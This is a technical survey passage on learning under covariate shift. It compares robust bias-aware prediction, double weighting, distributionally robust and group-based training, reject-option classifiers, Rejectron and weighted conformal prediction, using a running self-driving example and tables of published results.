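In the driving example, the robust classifier ignored the 20 dark, wet pictures because its only statistic mixed them with 980 others. Suppose the developers add the cue's agreement rate on dark, wet pictures as a separate statistic. The adversary must now match 18 out of 20, and the classifier predicts in line with the cue at night with 90% confidence. The ratio is still 1/30, so training raises the parameters until the score is about 66, thirty times what logistic regression would need. If the developers let the night-time rate be off by two standard errors, the adversary lowers it by that full amount and the confidence falls to about 77%.

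Features therefore limit what the adversary can do in the robust classifier, whereas in ordinary logistic regression they determine how the model extrapolates. With too few features, the adversary can satisfy the statistics with confident labels where the target has few inputs, and leave the rest of the target uncertain. Liu, Fathony and Ziebart (2017) illustrate this in *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* with two overlapping clouds of points. With first-order features, the average entropy on the target was 0.93 bits and the log loss was 0.74. Adding second- and third-order features reduced these to 0.73 and 0.53.

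Their remedy is a kernel, a measure of similarity between pairs of examples that acts like a very large set of features without requiring anyone to list them. They proved that with a sufficiently flexible kernel, a penalty that shrinks slowly enough and a correct density ratio, the log loss approaches the best possible as the source sample grows. The accuracy does too if both densities are also positive everywhere. The classifier's caution therefore fades with more data wherever the source has some coverage, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data this takes.

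They tested the method on six datasets. They created the shift in three UCI datasets by selective sampling. For Abalone, a dataset of shellfish, they trained on infants and tested on adults. For two MNIST handwritten-digit tasks, they added noise to the test images. The table gives the average log loss in bits for the kernel versions of the three methods and for a uniform guess.

| Dataset | Uniform guess | Robust | Unweighted | Weighted | Accuracy (robust / unweighted / weighted) |
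|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 2.00 | 1.92 | 16.41 | 87.69 | 38% / 37% / 33% |
| Segment | 2.81 | 2.53 | 9.62 | 83.75 | 71% / 70% / 37% |
| Sat | 2.81 | 2.44 | 205.27 | 111.57 | 33% / 30% / 28% |
| Abalone | 1.58 | 1.58 | 8.52 | 6.91 | 46% / 43% / 42% |
| Digits 7 and 9 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 87% / 85% / 86% |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 88% / 86% / 86% |

The differences in log loss are very large on the first four datasets, but the robust and unweighted classifiers differ in accuracy by only one to three percentage points. Most of the robust method's gain there came from lower confidence rather than better answers. On Abalone its loss was the same as a uniform guess's, so its probabilities carried almost no usable information, even though its top choice was right 46% of the time. The kernel also accounts for part of weighting's poor results. With plain linear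 features, the weighted losses on the first four datasets were 4.94, 4.01, 8.95 and 2.09 bits, still above a uniform guess's but far below the figures in the table.

Based on these losses, the paper recommends what earlier work had only suggested, that when the shift is large, "robust methods should be preferred if robustness or safety is a concern". It argues that the robust loss stays near or below that of a uniform guess, while the other losses can be arbitrarily high. This argument is sound if the system acts on the probabilities. If the system acts only on the top label, the results support a much weaker preference for robust methods, because the accuracies are so close. None of the experiments treated some kinds of error as worse than others.

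### Too much caution with many inputs

Small shifts in many inputs compound in the density ratio, as they do in the importance weights. In the earlier example, each of 100 independent inputs moves by 0.3. At the centre of the target distribution, the ratio is about 0.96 for any one input but about 0.011 for all 100 together. With the parameters held fixed, a score of 4 gives 98% confidence under the one-input ratio and 51% under the combined ratio. The classifier would be almost completely uncertain about a typical target point even though none of its measurements looks unusual on its own.

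Liu and Ziebart acknowledged in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) that the original method can be too conservative in such cases. They let developers specify a third distribution, p_gen(x), to express how far they expect the source statistics to generalise. The method weights the training examples by p_gen(x) / p_source(x) and multiplies the score by p_gen(x) / p_target(x). Setting p_gen equal to the source gives the robust classifier, and setting it equal to the target gives importance weighting. In a simulated example with noisy labels, the log loss on the target fell as they broadened p_gen from the source towards the target, then rose when p_gen reached the target.

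Developers can also make different assumptions about different groups of features, called views in the paper. If they believe that a view's relation to the label carries over to the target, they multiply that view's part of the score by the density ratio for that view alone, which is usually much closer to 1 than the joint ratio. If the assumption is false, the classifier will again be confident without good evidence.

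The paper tried this on documents in six categories, with versions in several languages. In one test, the classifier learned from English and French features and then classified documents with German and French features. A uniform guess has a loss of 2.58 bits. The original robust classifier had a loss of 2.44 bits and the version with views 1.88, compared with 10.39 for importance weighting and 11.04 for no weighting. In four such tests, the original classifier improved on a uniform guess by only 0.05 to 0.2 bits, and the version with views by 0.6 to 0.9. Some extrapolation was worthwhile here, as long as the developers knew which features to trust.

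In the same paper, the original robust classifier had an average loss of 1.80 bits on Spam, a dataset with two labels. A coin flip would have a loss of 1 bit, and importance weighting had an average loss of 0.97 bits. At least one condition of the original guarantee must therefore have failed. An obvious possible cause is error in the density ratio, which the experiments estimated from 100 training and 100 test examples.

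Another theorem in the paper bounds the error due to a finite sample. With m training examples and n features, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the worst-case loss of the trained classifier exceeds that of the best parameters by at most n log(2n/δ) / (4Mm). Here M measures how sharply curved the training objective is, and penalising large parameters ensures that M is above zero. The bound does not contain the mean squared weight, which makes the bounds for importance weighting uninformative. But under a large shift, even the best parameters may have a worst-case loss little better than that of a uniform guess. The theorem also assumes that the densities are known exactly.

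### Other losses and numerical labels

Log loss yields a simple formula, but for a system that must choose one label, the error rate may be all that matters. The 2017 paper shows that the game also works with 0-1 loss, which counts only whether a prediction is wrong, although the predictor must then solve a small linear programme for each input. Where source and target overlap, this version is more decisive than the log-loss version, but it also becomes uncertain where the source gives little support.

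Over 30 trials on each of four UCI datasets, the robust method and a support vector machine, a standard classifier, had accuracies of 83.4% and 82.0% on Seed, 82.3% and 74.8% on Vertebral, 54.7% and 49.7% on Vehicle, and 75.7% and 72.4% on Spam. The difference on Seed was not significant. Weighting the support vector machine's training examples did not change its accuracy on any of the four datasets. The results therefore show that the robust method can be accurate, but they provide little evidence about how well weighting works when it does change the fit.

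*Robust Covariate Shift Regression* (Chen, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to numerical labels, such as the distance to an obstacle. There is no uniform distribution over all numbers, so the developers must supply a base distribution, such as a broad normal distribution. As the density ratio falls to zero, the prediction approaches this base, so a narrow base would produce confident predictions where there are no data. *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2019) presents a neural-network version for choosing safe actions, and other researchers have applied the method to evaluating decision policies.

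### Extreme confidence and double weighting

The density ratio can also be too large. Suppose the car will drive almost entirely on rainy nights, so that ordinary pictures make up only 1% of the assumed target but 98% of the source. Their ratio is then 98. Logistic regression would turn a score of 0.1 into 52% confidence, but multiplying the score by the ratio gives 9.8, which means 99.99% confidence. If the classifier has picked the wrong label, its loss on that picture is about 14 bits.

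The classifier makes cautious predictions on inputs that are rare in the source relative to the target, but Liu and Ziebart note that its predictions become extremely certain where the target density vanishes. The game allows this because mistakes on inputs that almost never appear in the target add almost nothing to the average loss. This certainty is a serious weakness in a safety measure, since the operator may later send the car out by day or may have estimated the target badly.

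Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, deal with this by combining the two approaches. Importance weighting adjusts only the training examples, and the robust classifier adjusts only the scores. Their method uses a training weight β(x) and a confidence multiplier α(x) together, and requires only that α(x) × p_target(x) = β(x) × p_source(x). Source averages weighted by β then estimate target averages weighted by α without bias. One choice that satisfies this is

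β(x) = min(w(x), C) and α(x) = min(C / w(x), 1).

No training weight exceeds C, and the multiplier never increases a score. In the original driving example, with C = 10, a dark, wet picture has a training weight of 10 instead of 30 and a multiplier of 1/3. An ordinary picture keeps its weight of 0.41 and has a multiplier of 1. The table shows what each method does to a score of 4 with the parameters held fixed:

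| Method | Ordinary picture | Dark, wet picture |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 98% | 98% |
| Robust classifier | 99.99% | 53% |
| Double weighting, C = 10 | 98% | 79% |

Double weighting uses the same training weights as an importance-weighted fit with weights capped at 10, so the effective sample size again rises from 55 to 166. The capped fit is as confident on dark, wet pictures as if it had kept their full weight, whereas double weighting lowers its confidence on them by the same factor as it cut their weight.

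If B is the largest weight and C = B/√D, the paper's bound on estimation error is the same as for importance weighting with D times as many examples. In the driving example, D is 9, while the effective sample size triples. The two factors differ because the bound depends on the largest weight and the effective sample size depends on the mean squared weight. As with the earlier theorem, the bound applies to the distance from the best worst-case loss, which changes as the classifier becomes more cautious.

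The multiplier affects the scores of all labels equally, so with fixed parameters it never changes which label scores highest. The same is true of the ratio in the original robust classifier. Accuracy can still change, because training with different weights produces different parameters.

Segovia-Martín and colleagues measured error rates in 21 scenarios. In 16 of them, they created the shift by sampling from four standard datasets. The other five used posts from internet newsgroups, with training and test posts from different periods. They chose D without target labels by taking the value with the lowest worst-case loss. Double weighting had the lowest error, or tied for it, in 17 scenarios. Its largest gains were on the newsgroups, where its error rates were between 11% and 22%, compared with 34% to 43% for five other methods.

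Double weighting produced less than half of that gain. With D = 1, which fixes the confidence multiplier at 1 and leaves only the training weights, the paper's own classifier already had errors between 17% and 25% on the newsgroups. Double weighting removed a further two to six percentage points. It reduced errors more on Haberman, a small medical dataset, by 10 or 11 points, to between 28% and 35%. Always predicting the more common outcome would be wrong only about 24% of the time over that dataset as a whole, although the shifted test samples may have had a different mix of outcomes.

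In the same results, the original robust classifier had a lower error rate than ordinary importance weighting in 11 scenarios and a higher one in eight. They tied in two, so neither was clearly better by this measure. The study did not report log loss or count confident errors, which the robust classifier was designed to reduce.

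## Training for the worst case over unknown target populations

The robust classifier works only if the developers know which inputs the target contains. A company that sells the same pedestrian detector in many countries may not know this, since its customers drive on different mixes of roads. Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, is meant for this situation. The developers choose a set of possible target distributions, the uncertainty set, and look for the model with the lowest loss on the worst distribution Q in that set:

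min over models, max over Q in the set, of E_Q[L(x, y)].

In DRO the adversary chooses the target population, whereas in the robust classifier's game it chooses the labels. DRO therefore does not generally become uncertain where the source has no examples, as the robust classifier does. In most versions, the set contains only reweighted copies of the source, so training excludes inputs that the source never produces, and the model may be confidently wrong about them. Sets based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples must move to turn one distribution into another, can however include unseen inputs close to the source examples.

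Developers who can collect unlabelled inputs from the real target don't need to guard against a set of populations. Cai, Jiang and Li (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization*, estimated density ratios from such inputs and found that this helped avoid the overly cautious decisions DRO can produce.

### Moving inputs, or inputs and labels together

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, take the worst case over every subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α₀ of the source. This is the same as letting the adversary choose any weights between 0 and 1/α₀ that average 1. The weights may depend only on the input, as in covariate shift, whereas many other versions of distributionally robust optimization let them depend on both the input and the label.

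Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 5% on 90% of cases and 40% on the other 10%, and nothing else about a case predicts whether the classifier will be wrong. In 1,000 cases it makes 45 errors on the easy ones and 40 on the hard ones, for an average error rate of 8.5%. If α₀ is 10%, the worst subpopulation by input is the 100 hard cases, with an error rate of 40%. An adversary that can pick individual examples takes all 85 errors and adds 15 correct predictions, for an error rate of 85%. Other values of α₀ give:

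| Minimum share α₀ | Worst error rate by input | Worst error rate by individual example |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 50% | 12% | 17% |
| 20% | 22.5% | 42.5% |
| 10% | 40% | 85% |
| 5% | 40% | 100% |

More than half of the errors counted in the 85% figure are on easy cases. A real population could produce this pattern only if the relation between inputs and labels had changed, so the figure is far too pessimistic for covariate shift.

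To calculate the worst case by input, Duchi and colleagues use the formula

worst-case loss = min over η of { η + E_source[max(E[L | x] − η, 0)] / α₀ }.

Here η is a threshold, and only inputs with an expected loss above it contribute to the average. The formula replaces a search over infinitely many populations with a search for one number. The version for individual examples uses L instead of E[L | x], and its result is never lower.

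E[L | x] is hard to estimate because it is an average over many labels for the same input, and most datasets have one label per input. Duchi and colleagues assume that the expected loss changes gradually between similar inputs. Their adversary must then give similar examples similar weights, so it can't select an error without also selecting correct predictions nearby. The method reduces to ordinary training if the developers assume no change between inputs, and to the version for individual examples if they allow unlimited change. The guarantee is weak when there are many input variables. With ten, the error bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/11) at best, so halving it takes about 2,000 times as much data. In simulations with up to 50 input variables, however, the method had a lower worst-case loss than both alternatives once it had more than about 1,000 examples.

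They also used the method to predict whether convicted people would reoffend. They split the test data in seven ways, by age, race, sex and type of offence, and recorded the higher error rate from each split. Ordinary training gave error rates between 37% and 45%. DRO over individual examples raised them by 1 to 11 percentage points. The minimum share was 40%, so the adversary's set could consist almost entirely of misclassified examples. With the better of two smoothness settings, DRO over inputs lowered the error rate by 1 to 3 points on six splits and made no clear difference on the seventh.

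A set of target populations in which labels can shift as well as inputs is appropriate when the relation between inputs and labels may change. For example, an unmeasured factor such as income may affect reoffending and vary between populations. Duchi and colleagues therefore add a limit on how much unmeasured factors can alter the expected loss. A limit of zero gives the input-only method, and raising the limit moves the method towards DRO over individual examples.

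### The objection that DRO returns the ordinary classifier

Suppose a second classifier has error rates of 8% on the easy cases and 20% on the hard ones. Its average error rate is 9.2%, compared with 8.5% for the first classifier. When the worst tenth is chosen by input, the second classifier's error rate on it is 20%, compared with 40% for the first. When the worst tenth is chosen by individual example, the second classifier's rate is 92%, compared with 85% for the first. The adversary then picks the misclassified examples first, so DRO favors the classifier with fewer errors on the source, as training without DRO would.

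*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proved a general version of this for sets that contain every joint distribution of inputs and labels within some distance of the source, where the distance depends on the density ratio. If the loss is the error rate, a classifier with lower source error also has lower worst-case error, unless the worst case has reached 100%. Training in practice uses a smoother loss, such as log loss, but with unlimited data and an unrestricted model family, DRO still has a solution that picks the same labels as the best classifier for the source. With finite data and two labels, DRO amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss, which makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers.

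The objection covers the labels a classifier picks but not its confidence in them. Suppose that 80% of the cases with a certain input have label A and the rest have label B, and that the set of target populations contains every subpopulation with at least half of the cases. The adversary can raise the share of B from 20% to 40% by keeping all the cases with label B and dropping some with label A. A model trained with log loss then gives A a probability of 60% instead of 80%. It still picks A, so its accuracy is unchanged, but a system that acts on probabilities may behave more cautiously.

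Developers who need different decisions can restrict the adversary. Duchi and colleagues let it change only the distribution of inputs. Hu and colleagues instead ask developers to divide the data into groups and let the adversary change only the groups' proportions. In 12 comparisons, with groups based on classes or subcategories, this method lowered the worst-case error over group proportions in 11 and raised the ordinary error in 11. On a letter-recognition dataset, the worst-case error fell from 36.6% to 22.5% and the ordinary error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. Unrestricted DRO had a higher ordinary error than ordinary training in all 12 comparisons and a lower worst-case error in only two. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) also found that standard DRO sometimes did worse than ordinary training, with accuracy near zero on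 the worst group, and that group-based training partly solved the problem.

### Training on the worst group

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) presents the best-known group-based method. One of its datasets, Waterbirds, contains images of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water, so a model can do well on average by using the background to predict the type of bird. The groups are the four combinations of bird and background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. The adversary may choose any mixture of the groups, but a mixture's loss can't exceed that of its worst group, so the method minimises the largest group loss. It does this by giving more weight during training to groups with high losses. Because the groups depend on the label, a change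 in their proportions need not be a covariate shift.

At first the method made little difference, because large neural networks can fit every training example, leaving no worst group to improve. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, ordinary and group-based training were both 41.1% accurate on the worst group, blond men. Sagawa and colleagues solved this problem by stopping training early or penalising large parameters much more heavily than usual. They then compared the method with ordinary training and with importance weighting for a target in which all groups are equally common. In the third dataset, MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

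| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy (ordinary / weighted / group DRO) | Average accuracy (ordinary / weighted / group DRO) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% / 88.0% / 91.4% | 97.0% / 95.1% / 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% / 83.3% / 88.9% | 94.9% / 92.9% / 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% / 64.8% / 77.7% | 82.8% / 81.2% / 81.4% |

On the two image datasets, weighting produced most of the gain. On MultiNLI it did worse than ordinary training, apparently because it overemphasized the rarest group. Sagawa and colleagues proved that for convex losses, some fixed weights give the same model as DRO, but finding them is no easier than solving the DRO problem, and for neural networks such weights may not exist.

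Later tests reduced group DRO's apparent advantage. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried 50 random combinations of training settings for each method and selected the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. With this tuning, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA. Over four datasets, the average worst-group accuracy was 80.5% for group DRO, 78.8% for discarding examples until all groups were the same size, and 73.5% for ordinary training. Group DRO was clearly better than simple balancing only on MultiNLI. Much of the benefit came from using group labels to choose a model. When Idrissi and colleagues selected settings by average accuracy instead, which requires no group labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

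That knowledge is often missing. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested correction methods on image datasets where the smallest groups had only eight training examples and two validation examples. With two examples, a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and they found it unreliable for choosing settings. Group DRO also can't be used if a group has no examples. Methods that inspect what a model relies on generally did better in their tests.

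Developers still use group DRO where they can identify the groups. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by the combination of clinical tests they received, since doctors may order different combinations in future. *STaR-DRO* (2026) found that standard DRO gave a 70-billion-parameter language model lower losses than ordinary fine-tuning did. A version with more selective weights reduced the loss per group by a further 34% on average.

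### The size of the set

The size of the set of target populations determines how conservative the model is. In the example with two classifiers, the second has the lower error rate only if hard cases make up more than about 13% of the target population. A developer who considers only populations with a smaller share of hard cases should keep the first classifier.

Hu and colleagues give a formula for the effect of size when the adversary can change only group proportions. For one common distance, and as long as the size δ is not too large,

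worst-case error = ordinary error + √δ × standard deviation of the groups' error rates.

For the first classifier, the standard deviation is 10.5 percentage points, so the worst-case error is about 16% at δ = 0.5 and 40% at δ = 9.

This distance equals the mean squared weight minus one, so the set covers exactly the shifts whose mean squared weight is at most 1 + δ. δ would have to be about 17 to cover the rainy-night route in the driving example, and about 8,100 to cover the normal distribution shifted by 3. Duchi and colleagues' minimum share, α₀, limits the largest weight instead. The largest weight in the driving example is 30, so α₀ would have to be 3.3% or less. No α₀ above zero covers the shifted normal distribution, because its weights have no upper limit. DRO therefore needs very large sets in the same situations where importance weighting becomes unstable.

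*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) analyses the effects of making the set of possible target populations too small or too large. If the set is too small, the target lies outside it and the model has no protection against the part of the shift beyond the set. Once the set contains the target, making it larger adds no protection and can increase the loss considerably.

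Developers can't use held-out source data to choose the size of the set, because models trained with the smallest set tend to score best on source data. Labelled target data would show which size is best, but the developers have none. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that many methods rely on rules of thumb or even arbitrary choices, and proposes simulating a shift instead. The developers arrange the examples in each group by similarity, hold out the fifth at one end or the other, and choose the size that works best for minority groups in these tests. This helps if the real shift resembles the simulated one.

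Developers can also use what they know about the application to choose the size of the set of distributions. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) derives the size from estimates of how likely each input is to shift, and reports good performance even when the estimates are imprecise. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) increases the size until the loss stays within the promised worst case in a required share of test batches. In its purchasing example, the largest set contains every possible distribution of demand, and the guarantee holds if the buyer always orders the maximum, so a valid guarantee can still lead to a very wasteful decision.

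The method can tolerate some error in the assumed minimum subpopulation share. In a simulation by Duchi and colleagues, it assumed a minimum of 30% when the minority made up only 15% of the population. Its loss stayed within 1.2 times that of the ideal model for every subpopulation size they tested.

### Choosing sensors for unknown users

*Safe Distributionally Robust Feature Selection under Covariate Shift* (Hanada, Akahane and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to hardware. A manufacturer must decide which sensors to build into a product before knowing where customers will use it. Each customer will later retrain a model for local conditions, but can use only the sensors in the product. The method looks for sensors that no customer in the set would need.

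The method assumes that customers train linear models with a penalty that sets the coefficients of unhelpful sensors to exactly zero. The set of possible customers contains every assignment of weights between 1 − δ and 1 + δ whose average is 1. For each sensor, the method calculates an upper limit, over all these weights, on how strongly the data could support using it. If the limit is below the penalty, the sensor's coefficient is zero for every customer in the set, and the manufacturer can leave the sensor out. The method never removes a necessary sensor, though it may keep some unnecessary ones.

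In tests on 16 datasets, the method could remove fewer sensors as the set of allowed weights grew, so guarding against larger shifts meant keeping more sensors. The shifts in these tests were tiny. The weights could change by at most 1 in total, which for a dataset of 8,192 examples is an average change of about 0.01% per weight. Since δ must be below 1, no weight in the set can reach 2, and the guarantee doesn't cover the rainy-night route, which has weights of 30. Hanada and colleagues did not measure prediction accuracy, because removing sensors that no model would use can't change it.

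## Abstaining and prediction sets

A system that can pass a case to a person or take a fallback action need not answer every input. Its developers must decide how confident it should be before it answers, and they need measures of confidence that remain accurate when the input distribution shifts.

### The cost of errors and referrals

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a classifier that knows the true label probabilities. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that the classifier should abstain whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. Suppose an error has a loss of 100 and abstaining has a loss of 1. An answer that is right with probability p has an expected loss of 100 × (1 − p), so the classifier should answer only if p is at least 99%. If an error has a loss of 10 instead,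 the threshold is 90%.

A real classifier has only estimates of these probabilities, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. These errors can be serious under a large shift. The detector that is 99% confident on rainy nights but right only 80% of the time would pass the 99% threshold on every picture. Its average loss would be 20 per answer, compared with 1 for slowing down.

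The robust classifier from the driving example gives the rule more cautious probabilities. It is 96% confident by day and 51% confident at night, so with a loss of 10 for an error and 1 for a referral, the rule answers by day and refers at night. The unweighted fit is 95% confident everywhere, so the rule always answers. If the cue is right in 90% of night-time pictures, answering at night has an average loss of 1, the same as referring. If the cue is right in only 10% of them, the average loss is 9. But if the loss for an error were 100, the rule would refer the daytime pictures too, even with the robust classifier.

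### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes a framework for learners whose actions affect which examples they see. Inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner must either make a prediction or say "I don't know", in which case it sees the answer. With high probability, every prediction must be accurate, and the learner may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

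If the labels are noise-free and the list of hypotheses is finite, the learner can predict only when all the hypotheses that still fit the data agree, an approach that Taylor and colleagues discuss. Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with 1,000 says it at most 999 times. This guarantee holds for inputs in any order and from any distribution, so a shift does not affect it.

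If the correct hypothesis is not on the list, however, the remaining hypotheses can all agree on a wrong label, and the learner will output that label instead of abstaining. Long lists are also a problem because the learner may never stop abstaining. Suppose the label is "yes" when one measurement exceeds an unknown threshold, which could be any number. If each new input falls between the highest known "no" and the lowest known "yes", the learner will abstain every time.

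### Rejecting individual inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, avoided this problem by giving the learner a batch of unlabelled target inputs in advance. The learner returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which to use it. For any source and target distributions, the method guarantees with high probability that two quantities are small:

- the probability that a target input is in S and h gets it wrong;
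- the probability that a source input is outside S.

This is called PQ learning, after the symbols for the two distributions. No method is guaranteed to answer most target inputs, since a target may consist entirely of inputs that nobody could label from the source data. But where overlap is good, a method that rejects few source inputs also rejects few target inputs. If it rejects a share r of the source, the rejected inputs with weight at most Λ make up at most Λ × r of the target. In the driving example the largest weight is 30, so a method that rejects 1% of the source could reject up to 30% of the target.

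The algorithm, called Rejectron, has three steps:

1. Train a classifier h that makes no errors on the source examples.
2. Look for another classifier in the same family that agrees with h on every source example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the target inputs. If there is one, reject every input on which the two disagree.
3. Repeat step 2 on the remaining inputs until no such classifier exists.

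The algorithm works because the true labelling rule is one of the candidates in step 2. If h were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the target inputs, the search could find the true rule, so the algorithm would continue. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the target inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The algorithm never rejects a source example that it trained on, so with enough data it also rejects few new source inputs.

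With n labelled source examples, n unlabelled target inputs and failure probability δ, the rejection rate on the source is at most

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n,

and the error rate on the target is at most 2ε*. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is. For d = 10 and δ = 5%, a million examples of each kind give limits of 3.4% and 6.8%. With 10,000 of each, the limit on the error rate is 57%, which is useless. For some families no method can do much better, because the combined rate of errors and rejections can't shrink faster than √(d/n). Without a shift, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n.

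Rejectron also assumes that the family contains the true rule. If the family's best classifier has an error rate of η on both distributions, no method can guarantee that the error and rejection rates are both below √(η/8), which is 5% for η = 2%. In each round, Rejectron must also find the classifier with the fewest errors on an artificial dataset, which is computationally intractable in general, even for very simple families.

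Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simpler version on handwritten letters. They trained one classifier to tell source images from target images and rejected the images it classified as target images. Developers can use the same kind of classifier to estimate importance weights, so this amounts to rejecting images with large estimated weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues compared Rejectron with SelectiveNet, a neural network trained to abstain without seeing target inputs. When the target included capital letters and the source had only lower-case ones, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 0.8% and rejected almost only capitals. Its error rate was 77% on a target that contained thousands of near-copies of a few letters that another classifier had misread. The simpler version of Rejectron achieved low error on both targets while rejecting few source images. Seeing the target inputs therefore helped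 most when the target was concentrated on the classifier's mistakes. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that rejecting some groups of people more often than others can be harmful.

### Rejecting the whole target

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for methods that run in reasonable time. Their learner either rejects the whole target or accepts it and returns a classifier whose error rate on the target is, with high probability, at most ε. If the source and target inputs have the same distribution, the learner must accept with high probability. If the distributions differ, it may reject even when the shift is harmless. For example, if 40% of the pictures from a car's route are ordinary and 60% are dark and wet, the learner could reject all of them, while a PQ learner could still classify the ordinary ones.

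Their main method checks whether all products of up to k inputs have about the same average, or moment, in the target as in the source. If they do, it fits a polynomial of degree k to the source labels and uses its sign as the prediction. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so when enough moments match, polynomials that are close on the source are also close on the target. The true rule must lie between two polynomials that are close together on the source, but it need not be a polynomial itself.

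The amount of computation grows quickly with the degree. With 100 inputs, the number of products is 5,151 for degree at most 2 (counting the constant) and about 4.6 million for degree at most 4. The method makes no assumption about the target, but the source must have a simple known form, such as a normal distribution. For halfspaces, which are classifiers with a straight boundary, Klivans and colleagues found faster algorithms. They also proved that for some families, such as convex regions, any learner of this kind needs time exponential in the number of inputs, while ordinary learning needs time exponential only in roughly the square root of that number.

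Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that rejecting individual inputs is computationally equivalent to rejecting a whole target, even though it looks harder. The equivalence holds if the method must work for every source distribution. A learner that rejects a target has detected some difference between it and the source. Their procedure uses these differences to divide the inputs into regions, and it abstains in regions that contain almost only target inputs. The equivalence implies that, without assumptions about the source, no efficient method of either kind is likely to exist, even for halfspaces. They also showed that an efficient method exists for halfspaces under any source and target if the learner may request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the target.

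*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives the fastest methods for rejecting individual inputs. They train a classifier, then search for a polynomial whose average, among inputs with the same predicted label, is much larger over the target than over the source. They reject the inputs on which this polynomial is largest, and repeat. For several families of classifiers, including some with curved boundaries, this reduces the running time from exponential in the number of inputs to polynomial. The source must still have a simple form, such as a normal or uniform distribution, which pictures from a car's camera do not have.

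### Weighted conformal prediction

Conformal prediction works with any model and returns a set of labels instead of a single one. A set with one label is a definite answer, and a set with every label amounts to abstaining. Without a shift, the usual version has four steps:

1. Train a model on one part of the labelled data and set aside the rest, for example 1,000 examples, for calibration.
2. Give each calibration example a score for how badly the model did on it, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label.
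3. Add an infinite score to stand for the new input, and find the smallest threshold that at least 90% of the 1,001 scores do not exceed. This is the 901st smallest score.
4. For the new input, return every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

The set contains the true label with a probability of at least 90%, however bad the model is. This property, called coverage, holds because the new example comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples, so its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

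A shift breaks this symmetry. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restored the guarantee by weighting the scores. For a new input x, they give the score of calibration example i a share

w(x_i) / (Σ w(x_j) + w(x))

of the total, and they give the infinite score the share w(x) / (Σ w(x_j) + w(x)). The threshold is now the smallest score at which the shares of the scores up to and including it add up to 90%. This works because, if one knew all 1,001 examples but not which of them was the new one, the probability that it was any particular example would be proportional to that example's weight.

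If the infinite score's share exceeds 10%, no finite threshold reaches 90% and the set contains every label. With 1,000 calibration examples of average weight 1, this happens when w(x) / (1,000 + w(x)) > 0.1, or when w(x) exceeds 1,000 / 9, about 111. The limit depends on the required coverage:

| Required coverage | Weight above which the set is "any label" |
|---|---|
| 80% | 250 |
| 90% | 111 |
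| 95% | 53 |
| 99% | 10 |

In the example with normal distributions, the prediction set at 90% coverage is "any label" for about 1 in 80,000 target inputs when the shift is 1, 9% when it is 2 and 47% when it is 3. The same large weights that make weighted training unstable cause this method to abstain. Importance weighting and caution can therefore be combined, with a cautious method using the weights to decide when to withhold an answer.

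In the driving example, dark, wet pictures have a weight of 30. At 99% coverage, the prediction set for each of them would contain every label. At 90%, the method can give a definite answer, but very few examples determine the threshold. If the 20 dark, wet calibration pictures have the highest scores, the threshold for a new dark, wet picture is the third-highest of those 20 scores.

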